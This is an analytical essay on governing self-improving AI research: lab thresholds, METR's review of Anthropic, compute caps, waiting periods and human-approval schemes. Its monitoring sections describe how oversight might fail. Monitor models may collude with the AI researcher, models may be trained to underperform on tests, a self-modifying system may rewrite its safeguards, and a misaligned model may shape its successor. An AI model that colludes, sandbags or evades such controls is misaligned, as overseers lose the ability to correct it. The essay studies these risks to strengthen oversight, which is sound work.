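The share of a company's research that AI leads and the output of each researcher change before any benchmark score does, but both are easy to misread. If AI already writes 80% of the code, that share can rise by only 20 percentage points, even if AI also takes over deciding what to write. Output can rise because researchers do more low-value work. Trials that compare researchers with and without AI would measure AI's effect better, though Chan and colleagues warn that such trials take far more effort than surveys.

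Somebody also has to decide which metric values are dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on productivity and staff use of AI, but neither has proposed thresholds that would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

Spending on experiments may be the most useful early sign for outsiders, because companies must obtain chips before running experiments, and third parties can estimate chip use from public sources. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described a choice between using scarce chips for research and for serving customers. A company that shifts chips from customers to its own research probably finds AI researchers unusually valuable, although it might also be responding to a rival.

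The faster signals are best for deciding when to look more closely, and benchmark trends, which are slower, are best for confirming the findings. Companies' formal thresholds depend largely on the slower kind of evidence.

### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current version on 8 July. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

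- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- The doubling must plausibly be "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, and not to extra staff or chips.
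- If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would have to seem likely.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a company whose training compute and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At twice that rate, the company would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. If compute still only triples, software has to become 27 times as efficient instead of 3 times. In April, Anthropic clarified earlier wording that readers could have taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The clarified threshold is much harder to reach, because on Cotra's assumptions research labour has to become several times as fast to double the pace of progress.

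Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the threshold. Once it has, it plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, and systematically test its models' alignment. It also plans to outperform the participants in its public bounty program at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It will publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them.

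Nothing on that list slows the research. Under its previous policy, Anthropic would have stopped training at certain thresholds unless it could be sure the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic replaced that rule in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. At this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments".

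OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The High level requires stronger security, and at the Critical level OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

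The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. A model reaches the lower level if its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the higher level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Internal councils review the company's response, which includes stronger protection of the model's weights and, before large-scale internal use, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable.

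These policies would classify the same acceleration differently. A company moving at three times its old pace would be past Anthropic's threshold, well short of OpenAI's fivefold one, and possibly past Google DeepMind's, which has no number. OpenAI's halt is the strongest of the promised responses, but its measure of pace is the slowest to give a warning. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI would have to rely on its other Critical criterion, a superhuman research agent, to act sooner.

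### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

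METR wrote that, with only the report as evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. The lack of such reports becomes evidence only after people have used a model for some time, which is too late for a warning.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used an updated threshold. Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa reports that Anthropic nevertheless added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more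 informative, since one indicator implied 1.97.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, and METR's later ones ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

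On 26 October, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". In an amended version on 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

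On 9 November, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In a passage that Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace rather than on observations of current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

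The word "expect" in the policy made this possible. Without it, Anthropic would have had to wait for benchmark results from models that did not yet exist. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic had kept such forecasts out of METR's published assessment, and in the filing it didn't specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

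Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It had finished one of the planned measures beforehand, the jailbreak goal, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. However, that work covers safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and has little bearing on how fast AI research accelerates. Setting a threshold in advance should save time, but a company loses that time if it starts evaluating the implications only after the threshold is met.

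### How much progress fits into one assessment

METR worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. If Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it made about 22 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. In the growth calculation for fully automated research, a year of progress at today's pace eventually takes five weeks. At that speed, an 11-week assessment would span 2.2 years of progress at today's pace.

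The table also shows a longer delay, of 118 days. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, and Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had.

| Pace of progress | Progress during an 11-week assessment | Progress during 118 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 11 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Twice as fast | 22 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Five times as fast | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
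| A year of progress every five weeks | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |

Whether such delays are tolerable depends on how quickly progress accelerates. In the growth calculation, software progress reaches twice its starting pace after about nine and a half months. It reaches ten times that pace, enough to fit a year of progress at the starting pace into about five weeks, after about 17 months. A company that took 118 days to recognise the doubling would have used up about half of the seven and a half months between those two points before deciding anything.

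The calculation assumes that assessors cannot speed up as well. METR had to negotiate access, learn how Anthropic's data worked and interview staff, and a repeat of the study should go faster. AI could also do more of the analysis, although the assessors would then rely partly on the systems they were assessing. A company could save more time by updating a few agreed metrics every week and reserving the long investigation for unclear cases.

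Measuring progress in years at today's pace can also exaggerate how much changes during an assessment. Training a leading model from scratch can take three months or more. If that time didn't shrink, a company could complete at most about one such training run per available cluster of chips in 11 weeks, so assessors would face a few much better models rather than a long succession of them. But developers can improve existing models faster than that, and a single large improvement could make an assessment obsolete.

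### Objections to relying on warnings

A warning system works only if a signal comes before the danger. The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether there would be a distinct change to detect. One thought automation would come gradually and criticised the "all or nothing view" of it. Another expected a critical level, which models would reach when they could judge their own answers well enough that human time no longer limited progress. If the second researcher is right, measurements of the pace of progress might show little until models are close to that level, and tests of specific abilities would give an earlier warning.

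Danger may also rise without any acceleration. A company that progressed at a constant pace would trigger none of the acceleration thresholds, even if hardly anyone there still understood the research. Chan and colleagues suggest watching the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap when models produce more work than people can review, or when researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that people wouldn't accept.

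Outsiders also depend on insiders to report what they see. Of the 20 interviewees who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. Brinsa notes that METR could place unreleased models on its timeline because it knew when most employees had gained access to them. People who follow only public launches miss the period when a company is already using a model to help build its successor.

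Anthropic's disclosures show that a company will sometimes report unwelcome news, but two safeguards probably helped. A company selling shares can be sued if it leaves important risks out of its prospectus, whereas its safety policy is voluntary. Anthropic also has a policy that lets staff report violations of its safety rules and protects them from retaliation. A company that isn't selling shares and has no such policy would have neither safeguard.

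Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect some of this information confidentially and perhaps combine it into industry-wide totals, which would partly address companies' worry about helping rivals. But information is only part of a warning system. By mid-November, the public knew both METR's estimate and Anthropic's determination, yet nothing in Anthropic's policy required the company to slow down.

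The interviewees were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response when a developer crosses them. One researcher objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to represent. Anthropic's factor of 2, for example, is concrete, but nobody has shown that 2 is dangerous or that 1.9 is safe, and the company and its evaluators could still disagree about whether it had been reached.

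Others worried about timing and enforcement. A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. One researcher expected companies to pass some thresholds and find that nothing much happened. A researcher at a leading AI company said checking that companies complied would be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Another interviewee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule is hard to reinterpret.

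Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random. They invited 182 people and held 25 interviews in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what the objections are than of how many researchers share them.

The objections about timing apply most strongly to a single threshold that triggers a demanding response. A developer could instead tie light measures, such as an outside review within two weeks, to an early signal, and more demanding ones to later and firmer evidence. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible. False alarms would then do little harm, and the developer would have less reason to set its first threshold late.

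## Limits on self-improvement set in advance

A company's threshold takes effect only after someone has measured a change and decided what it means. A rule could instead restrict the research loop from the start, before anyone recognises a danger. In 2026, people in Washington and San Francisco began to call this "pacing", meaning letting AI development continue at a speed people choose. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

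Some proposals reserve certain research tasks for people, others cap the computing power used for research or the speed at which capability rises, and the simplest would ban full recursive self-improvement.

### Tasks reserved for people

A rule could forbid AI to do certain research tasks alone, such as choosing which experiments to run, to limit how much automated labour enters the feedback loop. If people must do 10% of the work, the same staff's output stays below ten times its original level, the ceiling described earlier. Reserving 20% for people lowers that ceiling to five times.

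The ceiling holds only while the reserved work takes as long as it did before. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours choosing an experiment and now takes ten minutes to accept an AI's suggestion. The company still obeys the rule, but the reserved work takes 1/48 of the time, so the ceiling is 48 times higher.

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed conditional limits in August 2026. The proposal would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to shift chips and staff toward spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer.

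Any such rule must distinguish routine automation from the dangerous kind. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing a broad spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding.

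The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) started a project on recursive self-improvement on 11 August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page lists the project's aims: to identify risk thresholds, to develop ways of monitoring systems that can modify their own behaviour and escalating concerns about them, and to write guidance with developers. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the project, asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

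Looking at configurations makes sense because the same model can be harmless in one and risky in another. A model that suggests a change to the training code, which an engineer then tests, is doing a routine job. If it can also make the change, start the training run and judge the result, it has closed the feedback loop. Auditors would need records of what each model was allowed to do, and they would have to decide which activities count as AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that auditors could learn to do this with some practice.

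### Caps on computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the most detailed plan for capping the share of computing power that an AI company spends on making its models more capable. Their example company spends 64% on this and 19% on serving customers. They would cap the first share at, for instance, 15% and let the company use the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

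A cap leaves fewer chips for experiments, for automated researchers and for training. It does not limit how much each chip can accomplish, since

effective computing power = chips × software efficiency

With a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency twice has the same effect as quadrupling the hardware. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.3, so slightly more than two doublings would offset the cut. If efficiency kept tripling every year, that would take about 16 months.

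But the cap also slows software research. By Cotra's formula, in which labour and experiments count equally, if the cap affected only experiments, software progress would fall to about half its old pace and catching up would take about 33 months. If AI did all the research and also ran on the capped chips, progress would fall to 23% of its old pace and catching up would take more than five years. These figures assume that the slower pace stays constant, whereas a loop with r above 1 would speed up again.

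Another weakness of a percentage cap is that the amount it allows grows with the company's total computing power. If that total grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, then after about 15 months a 15% cap would allow more computing power for research than the company used before the cap. A regulator who wanted to hold the amount of research hardware constant would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the absolute amount.

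The evidence is mixed on how much caps on computing power slow progress in AI software. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if computing power had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. But among the innovations that needed significant resources, the computing power required doubled every year, so a cap may become more restrictive over time.

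*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by contrast, presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. If task length had been doubling every 6.5 months, five doublings would take nearly five and a half years instead of under three. However, the model assumes that better algorithms require more computing power for experiments, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. A cap on computing power is therefore most reliable when self-improvement depends on getting more of it, which is also when the feedback loop is least dangerous.

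To show that it is complying, a company would log every job on its chips, classify each one and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. In the longer online version of the plan, Larsen and Dean admit that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic method. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

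They worry most about companies that do research on outside chips or label capability research as something else. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company with unmonitored chips could evade almost any limit on research, including limits that never mention computing power. For example, it could run a forbidden model on hardware that no auditor knows about.

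A cap could also end badly, with a burst of progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that this happens only if the restriction ends or fails suddenly and developers can then largely catch up. A company that had moved most of its chips to serving customers could move them back almost at once, which in the example would multiply its research computing power by 4.3. Raising the cap gradually would avoid that jump.

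### Speed limits and waiting periods

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increase computing power for new models. Computing power is only one input to capability, so a limit on the yearly rise in capability would be more direct, but capability is harder to measure than computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking an index of benchmark scores, including some private tests, and tightening the limits on computing power if the index rises too fast. Companies might train models to underperform on the tests, so auditors would have to check the training records for signs of this.

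On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for limiting AI capability (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The first is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

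Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which could delay a new model if someone independent judged the safeguards. But a ceiling that can rise doesn't limit anything until someone specifies how fast it can rise. OpenAI's proposed metric, perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. A rule based on it would also need evidence of how closely text prediction tracks dangerous abilities, such as skill at research or deception.

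Amodei's preferred speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. This would lengthen the delay in the feedback loop without changing the size of each improvement.

Burtsev's model shows why a wait matters more in a fast loop. The table shows the most an improvement's effect can grow in a year if every improvement has to wait, using the earlier reproduction number of 1.5.

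| Waiting period | If a cycle otherwise takes six months | If a cycle otherwise takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3-fold | 130-fold |
| 14 days | 2.1-fold | 28-fold |
| 60 days | 1.8-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 3.4-fold |

A waiting period would therefore do little harm if the loop turned out to be slow. The AI Futures Project, which suggested a wait of about nine months, hopes this will make the idea acceptable to people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly.

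The benefit shrinks if companies can avoid the wait. Amodei's rule would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make many improvements that were each too small to trigger the rule. It could also continue the research with older models during the wait. Even assuming that the rule covers every improvement, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are middle values from wide ranges, produced by a forecasting model that Lifland's own group built.

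Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the acceleration would delay full automation by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer wholly inadequate. He supposes that reaching dangerous capabilities will take six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

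Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

Caps and waiting periods would work better together, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026). A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect later. SB 27, a bill introduced in the California legislature on 8 December 2026, would combine the two from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very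 large model. During the waiting period, such a developer could still train and test a new model, run it for security and sell access to it, but could not use it for frontier research.

### Banning full recursive self-improvement

On 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, a group of civil-society organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). They objected that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and asked governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also called for an authority with power over models that companies use only internally, and for auditors who choose what to test and can publish what they find.

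Four days later the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme AI risks, demanded immediate limits. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had made the same request earlier that month. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

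Neither text defines how much automation would be too much. A ban only on self-improvement that involves no humans would still allow a company to automate 99% of its research, which could increase its output up to a hundredfold. A ban on all AI assistance would be easier to define, but it would forbid the data filters that companies have used for years. The condition for lifting a ban is just as unclear. If researchers had no reliable test of whether self-improvement was safe, the ban would either last indefinitely or end when politicians lost patience.

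On 21 September, OpenAI took a different approach in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes a mechanism for coordinating national and international standards, as well as common measurements and rules for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. These would help governments set and check a limit, but they wouldn't limit the loop by themselves. The document also lists "building an automated AI researcher" among OpenAI's goals, along with finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI aims to have such a researcher by March 2028.

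### Keeping powerful models inside the company

A company might also decide not to release a model it considers too dangerous, and use it only for its own work. This prevents outsiders from misusing the model for cyberattacks or weapons, and rivals from training their own models on its answers. But the research loop keeps running, because the company's researchers, who can do most to turn a better model into a better successor, still have the model. The loop may speed up if chips that would have served customers go to research instead. The company would also earn less from the model, which could slow its purchases of new chips, but that effect would take longer.

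In June 2026, Anthropic restricted some outside use for this reason, making Claude less helpful with requests aimed at developing frontier language models (Willison, 2026). The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that a company that has the best model and wants everyone to slow down should ensure that its own organization "can't use it". SB 27 would apply that logic by letting customers use a new model before the developer's own researchers could.

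Keeping a model internal also does not correct its flaws. If the model is misaligned, internal use gives it access to the code, data and tests that will shape its successor, and fewer outsiders can notice the problem.

### Developers outside the rules

All these limits depend on regulators being able to set a usable threshold, auditors being able to measure whether a company has crossed it, and the rules binding every developer who could build a dangerous system. Logs and audits help with setting and measuring the threshold. Binding every developer is mostly a political problem, because a national law doesn't bind foreign companies, and agreements between countries need their own verification.

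One country may still be able to act alone. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. By a rough calculation, if American developers used 15% of their computing power for research and Chinese developers used 64% of theirs, the Americans would still have about twice as much for research. But China could pool its chips in one project while American companies divided theirs, or obtain more chips if export controls failed, as Parrack acknowledges.

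The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. A year would be enough time for a short slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that a slowdown that long would require an international agreement.

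### The case against limits

Amodei supports slowing down, but he also describes the harm a delay could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a limit postpones such cures by a year, people will die who could have been saved, and nobody can undo that later. If r is below 1, the loop would have faded without a limit, so society would have accepted those deaths for very little benefit.

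Limits could also make AI less safe. Some people hope that self-improving systems will discover safety methods that humans have missed, and OpenAI plans to work on alignment with its automated researcher. A cap would hinder some of this work, because Larsen and Dean count any research that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. The extra time might also come too early. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant cap gains most of it while models are still fairly weak, when they help less with safety research and the danger is lower. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that regulators can tighten or relax as they learn more, since nobody can time a complete pause precisely.

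Some designs reduce these drawbacks. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap of around 20% raises the share of computing power that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so hospitals and laboratories could use existing models more while they waited for better ones. The AI Futures Project would also require companies to use up to 25% of their computing power for safety research and to publish the code and results. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would have to give the improvements to its rivals.

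Neither measure replaces safety research that only more capable models could do. Losing that research would be a serious drawback if such models found more flaws than they introduced or concealed. If they did not, that would be a reason to slow down.

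## Human approval and monitoring of automated research

A company could instead let AI systems do the research but require human approval at chosen points, so that no round of the loop could be completed without it. This rule would not require agreement on how fast AI should progress. However, the people giving approval would need to understand what they were approving and have evidence about the new model that they could trust.

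### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's scheme

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has published a detailed plan of this kind, *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026). Ginns, Preston and Murray did not propose a moratorium because it would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to it, and they do not expect that.

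In one proposed scheme, the AI model that does the research works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and can act on the outside world only through a gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It carries out only types of operation that people have already approved, and it can halt any of them immediately. It also keeps the record of what happened and sends a copy outside the company, so nobody has to rely on the model's account.

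A research project would then run as follows:

1. Human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers, and routine work goes ahead at full speed.
2. Anything harder to reverse needs a written case and a human signature. This includes changes to the process that will train the next model or to the tests that will judge it.
3. A monitoring model from the same company checks every action before the gateway carries it out.
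4. A monitor from a different AI provider must also approve everything that isn't routine, and it checks samples of the rest. It reports to an outside review panel, which can go past the company's board to a government body.
5. Any monitor can freeze the work immediately, but only a person on the outside panel can release it.
6. Nobody can create or promote a successor model without human sign-off.

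The scheme uses two monitors because only a model about as capable as the AI researcher can check everything it does, but a model from the same company may share the researcher's blind spots or collude with it. A second monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, just as a second safety study adds little if it rests on the same assumption.

One reason to keep the gateway separate from the model, given in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a system that can modify itself can also rewrite any safeguard that is part of it. The paper therefore recommends a human veto over self-modification, placed where the system cannot change it, and named people who cannot delegate their responsibility for it.

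Human approval between model generations gives people a regular chance to find flaws before they spread to later models. But if a model has also revised the procedure for building later models, finding no flaws in one generation is little evidence that the next will be sound. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends repeating independent tests on later versions, after the revised procedure has been used again. It found only limited evidence about systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedures.

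Ginns and colleagues checked their scheme against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments. The safeguards stopped three of them before they took effect. The cases were few and chosen by the people who designed the safeguards, so this can't be read as a 60% success rate. The result is still informative, because a scheme with this many layers fell short in a test its own designers set. The gateway blocks only actions that nobody approved, so a harmful change to the training process goes ahead if neither monitor flags it and the person who signs thinks it is sound.

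The scheme would also require a developer to show its most secret research to a rival's model, and Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the developer would have to be willing or legally obliged to do so. False alarms could be another problem. If a company's automated researchers took a million actions a day and the monitors wrongly froze one in 100,000, the outside panel would have to clear ten false alarms every day. The company would then press for less sensitive monitors. Neely (2026), in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*, accepts that a hard stop at the wrong moment is itself a failure, but concludes that organisations should plan the restart in advance rather than do without the stop.

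Some financial regulators doubt that putting a person in the loop achieves much. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. Accountability gives someone a reason to care about the outcome, but it doesn't ensure that they understand the work.

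### Testing whether people understand what they approve

Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approval without understanding is meaningless. They cite a 2024 consensus statement by researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which would require people to approve and take part whenever an AI system replicates or upgrades itself. A company could technically comply by having an engineer click "approve" on every request without understanding what the system is doing.

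Companies seem to be moving in this direction. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The person can do this without understanding the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments are a crude measure of attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say, but one would expect fewer per line if reviewers were struggling to keep up.

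The proposed audits examine people's understanding rather than the software. Each audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of runs by AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

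The auditors first study the code, the design documents and the results. They then call the responsible people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to learn what they should already have known. As in a thesis defence, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to compose answers. At least one team member must be able to answer each important question, but no single person has to know everything.

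A team that fails has to stop developing the contribution, and the company has to stop using any system that depends on it, even internally, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Individual staff would face no disciplinary action, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff. Teams could appeal to a review board.

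Auditors could examine only a sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f, the chance that a random audit finds a failure, is 25%, then 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If f is 5%, that chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues concede that when failures are rare, auditors have to look for warning signs instead of choosing what to audit at random. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but teams that use the same tools under the same deadlines may well stop understanding their work at the same time.

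Random audits can find one failure somewhere much more easily than they can find a particular dangerous change. If a company made 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits would miss a given contribution 98% of the time. The audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding, which is their main purpose, than at catching sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues regard them as a complement to technical controls on AI agents.

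The proposal requires team members to know their design, code and research process thoroughly. In a larger concession, it doesn't require them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands. Regulators can examine nuclear operators on systems whose principles are well understood, but nobody fully understands how a large AI model produces its behaviour. A team could therefore pass an audit without knowing whether its model is misaligned.

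Auditors would need to be as expert as the researchers and to work inside the company for months. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting in embedded auditors, and several American companies have promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that lets research continue only if people have shown that they understand it.

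### The cost of waiting for people

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how much human review slows an automated project. If review takes a fraction h of the original time and the remaining work becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the result for h = 10% approaches the tenfold limit described earlier. The table shows this for a project that used to take 100 days, including 10 days of review.

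| Speed of the automated work | Length of the project | Overall speed-up | Share of the time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 days | 1 | 10% |
| 5 times faster | 28 days | 3.6 | 36% |
| 50 times faster | 11.8 days | 8.5 | 85% |
| Instantaneous | 10 days | 10 | 100% |

As the automated work gets faster, the company gains less from speeding it up further and more from shortening the review. In the third row, doubling the AI's speed again would save less than a day, while halving the review would save five days. A rival that spent only 2% of the original time on review could run up to 50 times faster than the original process, so competition would push companies to shorten the one stage that keeps people informed.

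Anthropic expects that if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". At OpenAI, days of agent work per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026, according to Ginns and colleagues. If each researcher spent the same amount of time on review as before, each day of agent work would get one eleventh as much review time. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon said that staff had "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first had produced, and that about one and a half model generations earlier, people were still reading the code themselves.

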